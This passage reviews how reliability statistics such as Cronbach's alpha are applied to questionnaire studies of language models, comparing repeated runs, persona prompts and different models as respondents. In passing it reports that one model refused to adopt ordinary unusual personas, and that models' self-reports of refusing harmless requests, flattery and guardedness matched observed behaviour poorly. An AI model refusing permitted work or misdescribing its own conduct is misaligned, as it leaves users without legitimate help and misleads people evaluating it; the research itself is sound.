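*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) used a method that works even if runs are identical. In a *Q-sort*, the respondent ranks a set of statements against one another, and the researcher correlates two complete rankings. The correlation is calculated across statements, so it requires differences between statements but not between respondents. With ten runs per condition, two Qwen3 models had a perfect stability of 1.000 at temperatures 0 and 0.7, whereas GPT-5.1 had a stability of 0.473 at temperature 0. Highly stable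 runs could still fail to match the structure of human values.

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave clinical and personality scales to models including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 at several temperatures. It reports the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, and some values exceeded 200 per cent. The paper warns that a mean close to zero can inflate the coefficient, but takes the high values for depression, anxiety and guilt as evidence of substantial variability because those means were higher. Those means can't have been very high, because on a scale that starts at zero, a coefficient above 200 per cent over many runs requires a mean below a fifth of the maximum. A few extreme runs among many near zero would produce such a result.

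### Varying the wording instead

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, kept the temperature at 0 and varied the prompt. They combined five sets of instructions, five phrasings of the items, ten languages, five styles of option label and two option orders, giving 2,500 settings. In each setting, a model answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory, a common personality questionnaire. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across the settings, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 in a large human sample. Huang and colleagues took this as evidence that the questionnaire is reliable for the model.

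Huang and colleagues treat a questionnaire as reliable if the 2,500 rows hardly differ, but in classical test theory, making the rows more alike would tend to lower the coefficient. They concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo has satisfactory "Internal Consistency Reliability" without computing alpha, which they thought the changes of wording ruled out. A researcher could calculate alpha from their data by matching each item with its paraphrases and translations. It would measure how much the answers to different items vary together when the prompt changes.

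They also repeated the questionnaire every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, and compared the highest and lowest average for each trait with that trait's overall average. Only the highest average for Agreeableness differed significantly. This shows the model's scores stayed at about the same level, but it isn't a test-retest correlation. Both results make more sense if GPT-3.5 Turbo is one respondent and the settings are different ways of questioning it.

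A few unusual settings can also strongly affect alpha. Huang and colleagues found 77 outliers among the 2,500. Nearly all combined Arabic or Chinese with numeric option labels and a scale on which 1 meant "strongly agree". They suspected that the model had trouble interpreting the scale in those languages. In an invented example, ten items average 4.2 after scoring and vary only through independent noise with a variance of 0.40, so alpha is zero. If the model reverses the scale in 3 per cent of the rows, the average in those rows falls to 1.8 and alpha rises to about 0.81.

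### When the model invents the respondents

In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) had five models each generate 1,000 sets of answers to a 44-item questionnaire on how students motivate themselves and organize their learning. They wrote no personas, but their prompt told the model to create students, ten at a time, with names, ages, countries and fields of study, and to keep each student's answers consistent. Each row therefore represents a character the model made up, so the study falls between repeated sampling and persona prompting.

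Neither the four-factor nor the five-factor structure supported by earlier research fitted any model's data well. The exploratory factors for Gemini 2 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made partial sense. In both, three of the five scales merged into one broad factor, but the models handled most reverse-keyed items correctly. Gemini's scale scores were also suspiciously predictable from one another. On average, the other four scales explained 92 per cent of the variance in each one, and the researchers note that real data are much noisier.

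They didn't report alphas, but their standard deviations imply values of about 0.99 for Gemini and Claude and 0.85 for GPT-4o on the test-anxiety scale, which has only four items. Model fit was poor despite these values, which partly reflect the instruction to be consistent. The students are also not independent, because the model wrote each group of ten in a single reply, so the earlier students were in its context when it generated the later ones.

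An earlier attempt through the ordinary chat interfaces had the opposite problem. The whole dataset arrived within minutes and the scales were not meaningfully related to each other, so the researchers doubted that the model itself had produced the answers. A script that drew each rating independently would produce the same pattern.

### What a set of runs represents

Other researchers treat runs as repetitions rather than respondents. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) defines test-retest reliability as consistency across runs with the same prompt and parameters. Such runs can differ because of random sampling, tiny numerical differences in the computation, or an unannounced update by the provider. The paper also advises researchers to account for caching, in which a provider stores and reuses earlier results.

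*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to having models rate features of words, recommends computing Cronbach's alpha across runs, with the words as rows and the runs as columns in place of items. Alpha is then high when the runs agree about which words rate higher. A reader used to questionnaires for people could easily mistake this for the alpha of a scale answered by many respondents. The same nearly identical runs could have an alpha close to 1 as columns and close to zero as rows.

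The choice of respondent unit also determines what a result generalizes to. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) points out that a model with fixed weights is one system, with no population of systems to sample. A confidence interval from 400 runs of that model can describe how it would behave in further runs under the same conditions, but not how other models would behave.

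The *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey sampling, is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. In the earlier invented example, two runs of the same model correlate at 0.625, so 400 runs of one model have a design effect of about 250. For estimating the average score of models in general, those 400 runs provide as much information as about 1.6 runs from separate models.

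## Persona prompts as respondents

To find out whether two extraversion questionnaires measure the same thing, a psychologist gives both to the same people and correlates the scores. Repeated runs of one model can't be paired this way. If the software sends each item in a separate call, run 17 of the first questionnaire is no more closely related to run 17 of the second than to any other run, so the expected correlation is zero. Persona prompts make pairing possible because a researcher can put the same persona text before both questionnaires. If the model answers as a shy librarian and scores low on the first, it should also score low on the second.

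### The case for reproducible personas

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built a large validation study on this idea. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, they argue that reproducible personas supply the data needed for validation because they produce a wide range of scores and link each score on one test to a score on another. A single estimate of a model's personality doesn't supply this data, and neither does repeated random sampling. The argument holds even if the model has no personality of its own and the personas are unrealistic, because most checks on a questionnaire are correlations, which require scores that vary and can be matched across tests.

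They produced the data for each model in four steps:

1. They took 50 short biographies from PersonaChat, a dataset of dialogues, and told the model to respond in a way that matched the description. One biography describes someone who likes gardening, photography, travel and baking pies.
2. They combined each biography with five *item instructions*, such as "Thinking about the statement", and five *postambles*, which explain the answer scale in slightly different words. This gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 prompts, and each prompt served as one respondent.
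3. They used every prompt with each of 419 items, in separate calls. The items came from the IPIP-NEO, a personality inventory with 300 items, from the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and from 11 scales for related characteristics such as aggression and creativity.
4. They ranked the answer options by the probability that the model assigned to each, and recorded the most probable one instead of sampling an answer.

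The last step leaves no random draws in the rows, so the item noise consists only of each prompt's particular effect on each item.

Both inventories score the same five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Serapio-García and colleagues required alpha and two similar coefficients to reach 0.70. One of these, *McDonald's omega*, uses factor analysis to estimate the share of variance in total scores that comes from a single factor. They also wanted the correlations between the two inventories' scores for the same trait to average at least 0.60, and to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40. The table shows results for 12 of the 18 models, with ranges across the five IPIP-NEO traits.

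| Model | Alpha | Omega | Same-trait correlation | Gap to other traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95–0.98 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95–0.97 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.90–0.96 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90–0.95 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81–0.93 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84–0.96 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
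| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.87–0.93 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88–0.95 | 0.89–0.96 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75–0.93 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29–0.53 | 0.37–0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.03–0.05 | 0.21–0.26 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| PaLM 62B | −0.55–0.67 | 1.00 | 0.05 | −0.24 |

Six of the 18 models were base models, trained only to predict text, and all six failed. Of the 12 models further trained to follow instructions, only Mistral 7B Instruct had unreliable scores. Five models cleared every threshold: Flan-PaLM 62B and 540B, Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini are borderline, because the preprint gives their gaps as 0.42 and 0.43 in one table and as 0.39 and 0.38 in another. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for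 evaluating and shaping personality traits*. It also covers 18 models and limits the positive result to some models "under specific prompting configurations".

PaLM 62B had omegas of 1.00 alongside alphas that were poor or negative. The prompts probably moved nearly all of its answers up or down together, regardless of the items' content. This would produce one strong factor in the factor analysis, while the reverse-keyed items would lower alpha, as they did in the earlier comparison of 25 models. The third coefficient, *Guttman's lambda-6*, reflects how well the other items predict each item. It was above 0.9 for all five traits, as expected if the answers moved together.

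### How little a high alpha needs

The length of the IPIP-NEO, which has 60 items for each trait, greatly raises the alphas of the instruction-tuned models. With 60 items of equal variance, an alpha of 0.97 requires an average correlation between items of only 0.35. Flan-PaLM 8B's alpha of 0.75 for Openness, which the paper rates as acceptable, requires an average correlation of less than 0.05.

A few biographies could supply that much covariance. Serapio-García and colleagues describe the biographies as generic, and most are about things like food, pets and jobs, but at least six of the 50 describe the person's character or mental health. One person is "usually very shy", another is happy, and another has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out. Suppose that 49 biographies had no effect on answers to a 60-item scale, the remaining one lowered every answer by two points, and each item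 had independent noise with a variance of 0.40. Alpha would be 0.92, or 0.66 on a ten-item scale.

The 1,250 rows also contain far less information than 1,250 independent respondents would. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, note that changing the instructions and postambles had made no substantial difference in the earlier study, so each biography probably supplied 25 similar rows. If those 25 rows correlate at 0.9, the design effect leaves an effective sample size of about 55. Two pairs of biographies also repeat nearly the same sentences in a different order. The preprint's significance tests use a sample size of 1,250, which makes the correlations look much more certain than they are.

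Serapio-García and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They considered ordinary factor analysis unsuitable, partly because they had duplicated the personas across different wordings, which left too little random individual variation between rows. The same objection applies to the coefficients they reported, because omega is derived from factor analysis and alpha depends on the same covariances. But duplication mainly makes an estimate look more precise than it is, so the objection doesn't invalidate those coefficients.

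### Biographies, demographics and trait levels

Researchers use the word "persona" for prompts that contain very different amounts of information about the traits a questionnaire measures:

- A *biographical persona* is a few sentences about someone's life, like the PersonaChat descriptions.
- A *demographic persona* lists attributes such as age, sex, occupation and income, often copied from a real survey respondent.
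- A *trait-level prompt* states how much of a trait the character has, for example "extremely introverted".

Petrov and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 150 biographies from PersonaChat and with 1,000 demographic descriptions of participants in a BBC personality survey. The models answered 104 items from 13 scales, in separate calls at temperature 0. With the biographies, the alphas were at least 0.70 except for GPT-3.5's Extraversion (0.58) and Verbal Aggression (0.63). With the demographic descriptions, only three of GPT-3.5's 13 alphas and four of GPT-4's reached 0.70, and some were between 0.10 and 0.50.

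Petrov and colleagues conclude that answers from simulated personas are poor signals of underlying traits, and they doubt that the models can simulate individuals. Their results are a fair warning against replacing survey participants with demographic personas, but weaker evidence of a defect in the models. Even a perfect simulator could have a low alpha in this design, because people of the same age, sex, occupation and income still differ a great deal in extraversion, and the prompt contains no information about those differences.

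For example, suppose that ten items each have a variance of 1.0 in people, that every pair has a covariance of 0.30, and that demographics account for 5 per cent of that covariance. Alpha in people is then 0.81. A perfect simulator that received the items in separate calls at temperature 1 would reproduce the distribution of answers to every item, but the covariance between items would be only 0.015 and alpha would be 0.13. At temperature 0, which Petrov and colleagues used, the random variation disappears too, and alpha depends on whether the demographic differences are large enough to change the most probable answer.

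Putting the whole questionnaire in one conversation might help, because the first few answers would establish what sort of 45-year-old teacher the model was portraying. Petrov and colleagues decided against this, citing an earlier finding that access to previous answers made no significant difference to GPT-3's aggregate scores. However, average scores can stay the same while the item covariances used to compute alpha change.

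The better result for biographies also calls for caution. With a biographical persona, GPT-3.5 answered most Big Five items with a 3, the neutral option. If a few distinctive biographies supplied most of the covariance, as in the example of the one influential biography, we would expect high alphas even with mostly neutral answers.

With trait-level prompts, the researcher decides the ranking of the respondents in advance. In a separate experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues created such prompts by adding adjectives to the biographies at nine levels, from "extremely" introverted, silent and timid to "extremely" extraverted, talkative and bold. The adjectives match characteristics that the IPIP-NEO's extraversion items measure, such as gregariousness and assertiveness. To answer all the extraversion items consistently, a model needs only to understand the prompt and keep to it.

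With these prompts, Flan-PaLM 540B's median Extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the nine levels are evenly spaced between those values, the variance between them is about 1.6, compared with 0.60 for the personas in the earlier worked example. Ten items with a noise variance of 0.40 each would then have an alpha of about 0.98. Serapio-García and colleagues used these prompts to check whether scores followed the instructions rather than to estimate reliability, and the prompts are much better suited to that check.

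*LMLPA*, whose alphas were all above 0.8, used trait descriptions in its reliability tests. Its system prompts, adapted from a template by Serapio-García and colleagues, described both a persona and its personality. The model answered open-ended questions at temperature 0, and a second AI system converted the answers into scores. Alpha would be low only if the first model failed to express the personality in its prompt or the second failed to recognize it. The high alphas are useful evidence that the scoring system can detect a personality when a model has been told to display one, but they provide little evidence about whether GPT-4 Turbo's answers would be consistent without those descriptions.

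Prompts that specify a trait level almost guarantee a high alpha, but weaker models may fail to follow them. For example, Llama 2-Chat 7B's median Neuroticism score rose only from 2.97 at the lowest prompted level to 3.50 at the highest. A low alpha with such prompts is therefore more informative than a high one.

### Whether the answers separate into five traits

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues gave 100 personas the BFI-2, a revised Big Five questionnaire with 12 items for each trait. With separate calls, the average alphas were 0.70 for GPT-3.5, 0.85 for Llama 2 70B Chat and 0.90 for GPT-4. Human answers to this questionnaire separate cleanly into five components, but no model's answers did. Only GPT-4's answers showed much distinction between ordinary and reverse-keyed items, and even that was limited.

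They then tested how well several models of personality fitted the data, using an index that is 1 for a perfect fit and at least 0.95 for an acceptable one. When all the items for a trait depended on one factor, the average fit was poor for both GPT-4 (0.74) and people (0.79). When each trait had three narrower factors, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion, the fit improved to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.50 for GPT-4. The second comparison is stronger evidence that GPT-4 and people differ, because adding the narrower factors had opposite effects on the fit.

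Sühr and colleagues argue that neither alpha nor omega can be interpreted as reliability when the factor model fails. Serapio-García and colleagues disagree. They score each trait as a simple average of its items, and see no need to check the factors if those averages are reliable and correlate with other tests as they should. Their position is workable for predicting one score from another, but harder to defend if the aim is to show that a model's answers reflect the same five traits as people's.

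In their own exploratory analysis, more than 72 per cent of items loaded on the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45 per cent did for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, even though it had passed every reliability and validity threshold. Petrov and colleagues also found that correlations between different traits were much higher with biographical personas than in human data.

Still, the design used by Sühr and colleagues can't show whether models can portray five separate traits. Their abstract refers to prompts "designed to 'steer'" models towards particular personality types, but the persona in their example is a vegan who does yoga, meditates and works in marketing. Such biographies may not vary along five independent dimensions, and the factors can only describe how they do vary. A sample of 100 rows is also small for a 60-item questionnaire.

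The two studies agree more closely on internal consistency than their conclusions suggest. Sühr and colleagues noticed that their alphas were well below those for the PaLM models, and gave the length of the IPIP-NEO as one possible reason. Length is enough to explain the difference for GPT-3.5. A 12-item scale with an alpha of 0.70 would have an alpha of 0.92 if it had 60 items of the same quality, and the average alpha for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the IPIP-NEO was 0.93.

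### Richer personas and newer models

These studies used models released in 2024 or earlier. Later researchers have tried to make personas more informative without simply stating trait levels. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) builds each persona from personality-related language collected in interviews, with questions based on the methods psychologists use to develop scales. In three experiments, the paper reports more human-like variation in the simulated data and some ability to predict personality-related behaviour. This approach is promising because demographic personas leave out most of what distinguishes one person from another.

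But more detail does not always help. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including demographics, hobbies and a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. They compared the models' answers to the Big Five Inventory with those of 2,058 people in the United States. They describe a *persona collapse*, in which personas that differ in many ways give answers that fall into a few clusters.

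The table gives some of their results. *Fidelity* is the rank correlation between the trait level in the prompt and the score. The *high–low difference* is the distance between personas with high and low trait levels, in within-group standard deviations. For *coverage*, Xiao and colleagues drew a small region around each person's answers and calculated the share of regions that contained at least one persona. The ICC in the last column is for the language of written self-introductions, not questionnaire scores.

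| Model | Fidelity | High–low difference | Coverage | Language ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.505 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.92 | 7.7 | 0.44 | 0.412 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 13.7 | 0.64 | 0.338 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 7.8 | 0.47 | 0.328 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 4.1 | 0.16 | 0.275 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.92 | 9.6 | 0.56 | 0.231 |
| HER-32B | 0.93 | 11.0 | 0.38 | 0.221 |
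| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.166 |

Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 exaggerated the trait levels. Xiao and colleagues compare the high–low differences with typical human group differences of 0.1 to 0.5, and note that psychologists would already call a difference of 2 "huge". That comparison is too severe, because those human groups were not selected for high or low levels of the trait. If a researcher split a normally distributed human sample into thirds by its own scores, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about 4.1. Two models are close to this figure, but the five largest differences are at least about twice as big.

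Alpha would not show the exaggeration and would probably be higher because of it. If the three trait levels are equally common and evenly spaced, Qwen3-32B's difference of 13.7 means the level stated in the prompt accounts for about 97 per cent of the variance in trait scores. If all the items shifted equally, alpha would be at least 0.97, even though the respondents formed three tight groups on each trait.

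When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage grew slowly and stayed far below the human level. Some of the gap comes from the design, because they deliberately combined attributes to test unusual people rather than match the mix of people in the human sample. They also tested mostly open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and no general-purpose GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

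For the language ICC, Xiao and colleagues had each persona write three self-introductions at temperature 0.9, then measured seven features of the texts, such as length, variety of vocabulary and use of emotional words. Qwen3-4B had an average ICC of 0.505, so about half of the variation in these features came from differences between personas. MiniMax-M2-Her averaged 0.166, which means about five sixths of the variation came from differences between texts by the same persona.

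A higher ICC did not mean that the characters were more distinctive. Qwen3-4B often followed a template, and 13.6 per cent of its introductions began with the same sentence pattern. Formulaic text has little random variation, so even modest differences between personas make up a large share of the total variation.

Some personas may never become respondents because the model refuses to adopt them. HER-32B refused to introduce itself as certain characters, including a neurotic, disagreeable accountant with no education, on the grounds that the profile was contradictory. Xiao and colleagues had deliberately kept neurotic, disagreeable accountants in the set because such people exist. If a model refuses mainly the unusual personas, the remaining respondents will be more alike than the researcher intended.

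## Different models as respondents

A hospital choosing a chatbot may want to know which of several models is the most cautious. The models are then the objects of measurement, so giving each model one row of the table fits the question. Developers train models separately, a model outlasts any one conversation, and the differences between models exist before a researcher writes a prompt. Researchers can also match models across tests, as they can with personas, but without relying on a supplied description. For example, they can give the same model a second questionnaire, or compare its answers with how it behaves when a user asks for help.

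Different models are the most natural respondents for many evaluations. They are hard to use this way because researchers have only a few dozen of them, many are related, and nobody has defined the population they come from.

### A questionnaire written for models

Juan Manuel Contreras used models as respondents in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Earlier studies had found that models' answers to human questionnaires predict their behaviour poorly, possibly because the questionnaires ask about human traits. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, flattering users and adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 are statements to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 are scenarios with four possible responses. In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in separate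 calls at temperature 1.

For the factor analysis, Contreras used the first 15 runs of each of the 25 models, which gave 375 rows. He weighted each row by 1/15, so that each model counted once and the effective sample size was 25. He kept 100 of the 240 statements, which formed five scales. To calculate alpha, he averaged each model's answers to each item over its runs and used the 25 models as rows. Averaging raises the coefficient by removing random noise.

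The table compares these alphas with alphas from an appendix that uses each model's 30 runs as the rows. The next column gives the correlation between scores from the first and second halves of the runs, and the last gives the correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour.

| Scale | Items | Alpha, models as rows | Median alpha, one model's runs as rows | Cross-run correlation | Correlation with human ratings |
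|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 0.972 | −0.03 | 0.991 | 0.18 |
| Deference | 26 | 0.974 | −0.13 | 0.965 | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | 16 | 0.936 | −0.02 | 0.975 | −0.14 |
| Boldness | 10 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.992 | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 19 | 0.940 | 0.08 | 0.994 | 0.40 |

The two columns of alphas come from the same items, models and answers. With models as rows, every alpha is at least 0.93. With runs as rows, the 125 alphas (25 models on five scales) have a median of −0.02, and 122 of them lie between −0.86 and 0.49, roughly the spread that chance would produce with 30 rows. By the earlier derivation, separate calls should produce such low values however much the answers vary, although the paper attributes them to answers that vary little from run to run. The other three alphas are exactly 1.00, which independent calls should almost never produce, so they may come from an error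 in the data or the code.

The cross-run correlations are also very high, but they are computed from averages of 15 runs. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with the number of repetitions, implies correlations between single runs of about 0.65 for Deference and 0.92 for Verbosity. Contreras also warns that cross-run stability is based on repeated answers from the same 25 models and doesn't show that the factors would appear in a new sample of models.

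### What the high alphas reflect

Contreras selected the 100 statements because they grouped together in these 25 models, which favours a high alpha. The 44-item Big Five Inventory, which the same models also answered 30 times, gives a rough comparison because nobody chose its items to suit them. Its alphas were 0.781 for Openness, 0.715 for Conscientiousness, 0.797 for Neuroticism and 0.631 for Agreeableness, and the value for Extraversion was very low, as discussed earlier. Boldness and Openness both have ten items, so length can't explain why Boldness has the higher alpha. The difference could come from better-suited content, the selection of items, or both.

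A general tendency to agree with statements may also have raised alpha. Contreras wrote about half the statements as reverse-keyed, but after the factor analysis reassigned them, all the items within each scale are scored in the same direction, so this tendency would move them together. For example, a model gets a high Responsiveness score by disagreeing with all 29 statements, including one about treating a user's instructions as a starting point and another about following instructions exactly as stated. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest Responsiveness score, 1.49, which means that its average answer to the 29 statements was about 4.5 out of 5. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may inflate internal consistency, though he names only Boldness and Verbosity as scales that lack items in both directions.

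The scenarios were meant to measure the same 12 tendencies as the statements, but they ranked the models quite differently. The correlations between the two formats averaged −0.067. A hospital that used the statements to find the most cautious model could therefore pick a different one than it would have with the scenarios, even though the scales built from the statements had excellent alphas.

Contreras also tested the scales against behaviour. Each model answered 20 everyday requests, such as a question about boiling an expensive steak, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of the 2,500 replies. The models' scores on the five scales correlated with these ratings at 0.09 on average (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

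Noise in the ratings can't explain most of this gap. A panel of three AI judges rated all the replies, and its ratings of the models correlated with the human ratings at 0.51 on average. Contreras estimated from the reliability of the human ratings that correlations between 0.55 and 0.78 were possible, depending on the scale. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings and still correlated at −0.14. However, the test used only 20 requests, which he had written for an earlier version of the scales, and the correlations might be higher with more varied requests.

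### How the prompt changes the differences between models

The prompt still has an influence when models are the rows. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Hubert Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models under three prompts. The neutral prompt didn't specify who the respondent was. The human-simulation prompt asked for the answers of a typical human and told the model not to answer as an AI. The LLM-analog prompt told the model to answer as itself, using whatever in its functioning corresponded to the human experience in the item. Each model answered each item in a separate call.

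The geometric mean of the variance between models across 1,310 items was 0.87 with the neutral prompt, 0.34 with human simulation and 1.04 with the LLM-analog prompt. Asking the models to answer as a typical human reduced the variance by about 61 per cent compared with the neutral prompt, perhaps because the models have similar ideas of what a typical human would say.

The effect on alpha depends on which part of the variance shrinks. Suppose a ten-item scale has the neutral item variance of 0.87, of which 0.25 is shared by all the items. Its alpha is 2.5/(2.5 + 0.62) = 0.80. If human simulation reduces the item variance to 0.34 by shrinking every part by the same factor, alpha is still 0.80. If the shared part instead falls to 0.05, alpha is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.29) = 0.63. Alpha rises if the random noise shrinks proportionally more than the shared part.

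Some of the noise probably disappeared. The retest correlation of 0.55 for three items, mentioned earlier, implies that about 45 per cent of the variance under the neutral prompt was noise. That noise variance, roughly 0.39, is more than the total variance under human simulation. The shared part of the variance may have shrunk too. Items on which disagreement fell most tended to lose more of their *loading*, the strength of their relationship with the main factor of their questionnaire, but the rank correlation was only −0.215.

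A change of prompt can also reorder the models. Plisiecki and colleagues built a score that gave more weight to items on which human simulation had reduced disagreement. The models' rankings on this score under the neutral prompt and the LLM-analog prompt had a correlation of 0.482. Someone who wants to compare models regardless of prompt wording should count this reordering as error. Neither alpha from a single prompt nor a retest with the same prompt would include it.

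One dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in the 45 questionnaire scores under the neutral prompt. The researchers interpret it partly as a willingness to claim inner experiences and partly as a tendency to avoid socially desirable answers. Scores on an empathy questionnaire had an absolute correlation of 0.946 with this dimension. If the models differ mainly along it, an empathy scale can have a high alpha because its items all reflect this dimension, even if they share nothing specific to empathy.

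The alphas in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* are harder to interpret. The study gave the BFI-2 and ten other questionnaires to 22 models, and reports alphas of 0.749 to 0.885 for the five BFI-2 traits. It doesn't specify what counted as a respondent. Its 2,013 completed questionnaires come to 183 for each of the 11 instruments, so the alphas could have been computed from 22 model averages or from 183 single runs. The prompt, in Russian, contained the whole questionnaire, so answers could influence one another. It also told the model that it was a human, which may have made the models more alike.

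The paper cites these alphas as evidence that the models give internally consistent answers. But if the rows were models, the alphas could be this high even when the answers within each model varied independently, as in Contreras's study.

### Few models and many items

Even if models are the right respondents, there may be too few of them to show which items belong together. With 25 independent respondents, two unrelated items will correlate above 0.4 or below −0.4 about 5 per cent of the time. Contreras's 240 statements form 28,680 pairs, so nearly 1,400 pairs would correlate that strongly by chance if none of the statements were related.

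A researcher could build a convincing scale from such chance correlations. They could start with one of 240 unrelated statements and add the 11 or so others that happen to correlate with it at more than 0.4 in either direction, reverse-scoring those with negative correlations. The added items would correlate with the first at about 0.47 on average, and with one another at about 0.47² = 0.22. Alpha for the resulting 12-item scale would be about 0.81. More runs of the same models would reproduce this value, because each model's average answers would hardly change. In a new set of models, the expected alpha would be about zero.

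This example shows why a check needs different models, not just different runs. Splitting the runs into halves on the same models gave congruence coefficients of at least 0.957, where 1 means that two factors have the same pattern of loadings. Repeating the analysis with one row of averages for each model gave at least 0.990, and 218 of the 240 statements kept their main factor. The example doesn't show that Contreras's factors are accidents, because six of the 16 Guardedness items come from the 20 statements he wrote about refusing requests, and a random selection would include only one or two.

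The analysis of averages is a good answer to the objection that random variation between runs produced the factors. Contreras also describes it as the strongest safeguard against fitting the peculiarities of this set of models, but both checks use the same 25 models, so neither can show whether a pattern exists only in those models.

Plisiecki and colleagues compared different sets of models, but for another purpose. They repeatedly split their 50 models into random halves and ranked the items in each half by how much human simulation had reduced disagreement. The two rankings correlated at 0.575 on average, so the results carried over only moderately from one half to the other, even though both halves came from the same collection. Random noise probably also lowered the correlation, because each model had usually answered an item only once per prompt.

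Missing answers can reduce the number of rows further. Plisiecki and colleagues estimated each questionnaire's structure using only models that had answered every item. With the neutral prompt, 16 of the 45 questionnaires had at least as many items as complete rows. The COPE Inventory, which asks how people cope with problems, had 30 usable items and two complete rows. With only two respondents, all the items on which they differ correlate perfectly, so the first component explained 100 per cent of the variance. Plisiecki and colleagues recognize this and don't treat the result as evidence of a single dimension.

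Models that refuse to answer questions about feelings are more likely to be missing from such analyses. The remaining models may then be more alike than the full set, which would tend to lower alpha.

### Related models and unusual models

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they aren't independent evidence of how models differ. Contreras's sample included four models from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, and two from DeepSeek. The three Anthropic models had the three highest Responsiveness scores and three of the four highest Deference scores. If scores for models from the same developer correlated at 0.5, the average across his 25 models would be about as precise as an average across 16 unrelated ones.

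But models from the same developer can answer very differently. On the main dimension found by Plisiecki and colleagues, the 50 models ranged from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54. Keeping one model per developer would discard real differences, and the result would depend on which model the researcher kept.

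Contreras instead repeated the factor analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. At least 90 of the 100 retained items stayed on their original factor in every repetition. In 13 of the 17 repetitions, all five factors had a congruence of at least 0.90 with the originals. The lowest congruence was 0.806 without Anthropic's models, 0.839 without Google's and 0.611 without OpenAI's. This test is more relevant than splitting the runs because it changes the set of models. It is still mild, since every repetition kept at least 21 of the original 25 models, so most accidental correlations would survive.

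The value of 0.611 was for Verbosity, and much of it is probably due to one small model, GPT-5.4 Nano. Its Verbosity score was 3.72 standard deviations below the average, while the other three OpenAI models were slightly above average. It accounts for more than half of the variance in Verbosity between the 25 models. If it were removed and the measurement error stayed the same, alpha would fall from 0.94 to about 0.86.

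GPT-5.4 Nano may also explain much of the Verbosity scale's apparent success. Human raters found its replies unusually brief too, 1.77 standard deviations below average, which raises the correlation between self-description and behaviour. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, that correlation fell from 0.40 to as little as 0.20.

Small or weak models often widen the range of scores in this way. Keeping them can be reasonable, because people use small models and GPT-5.4 Nano may really be less wordy. But the higher alpha they produce won't help anyone choose between the other models.

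Adding more models would make the estimates more precise, but it wouldn't settle which population the models represent. Contreras chose his models to cover different sizes, countries and technical designs. A sample weighted by how many people use each model would contain fewer obscure models, and a sample of everything available for download would contain many close variants. These three samples could give different alphas for the same questionnaire, and none is the obvious equivalent of a national sample of adults.

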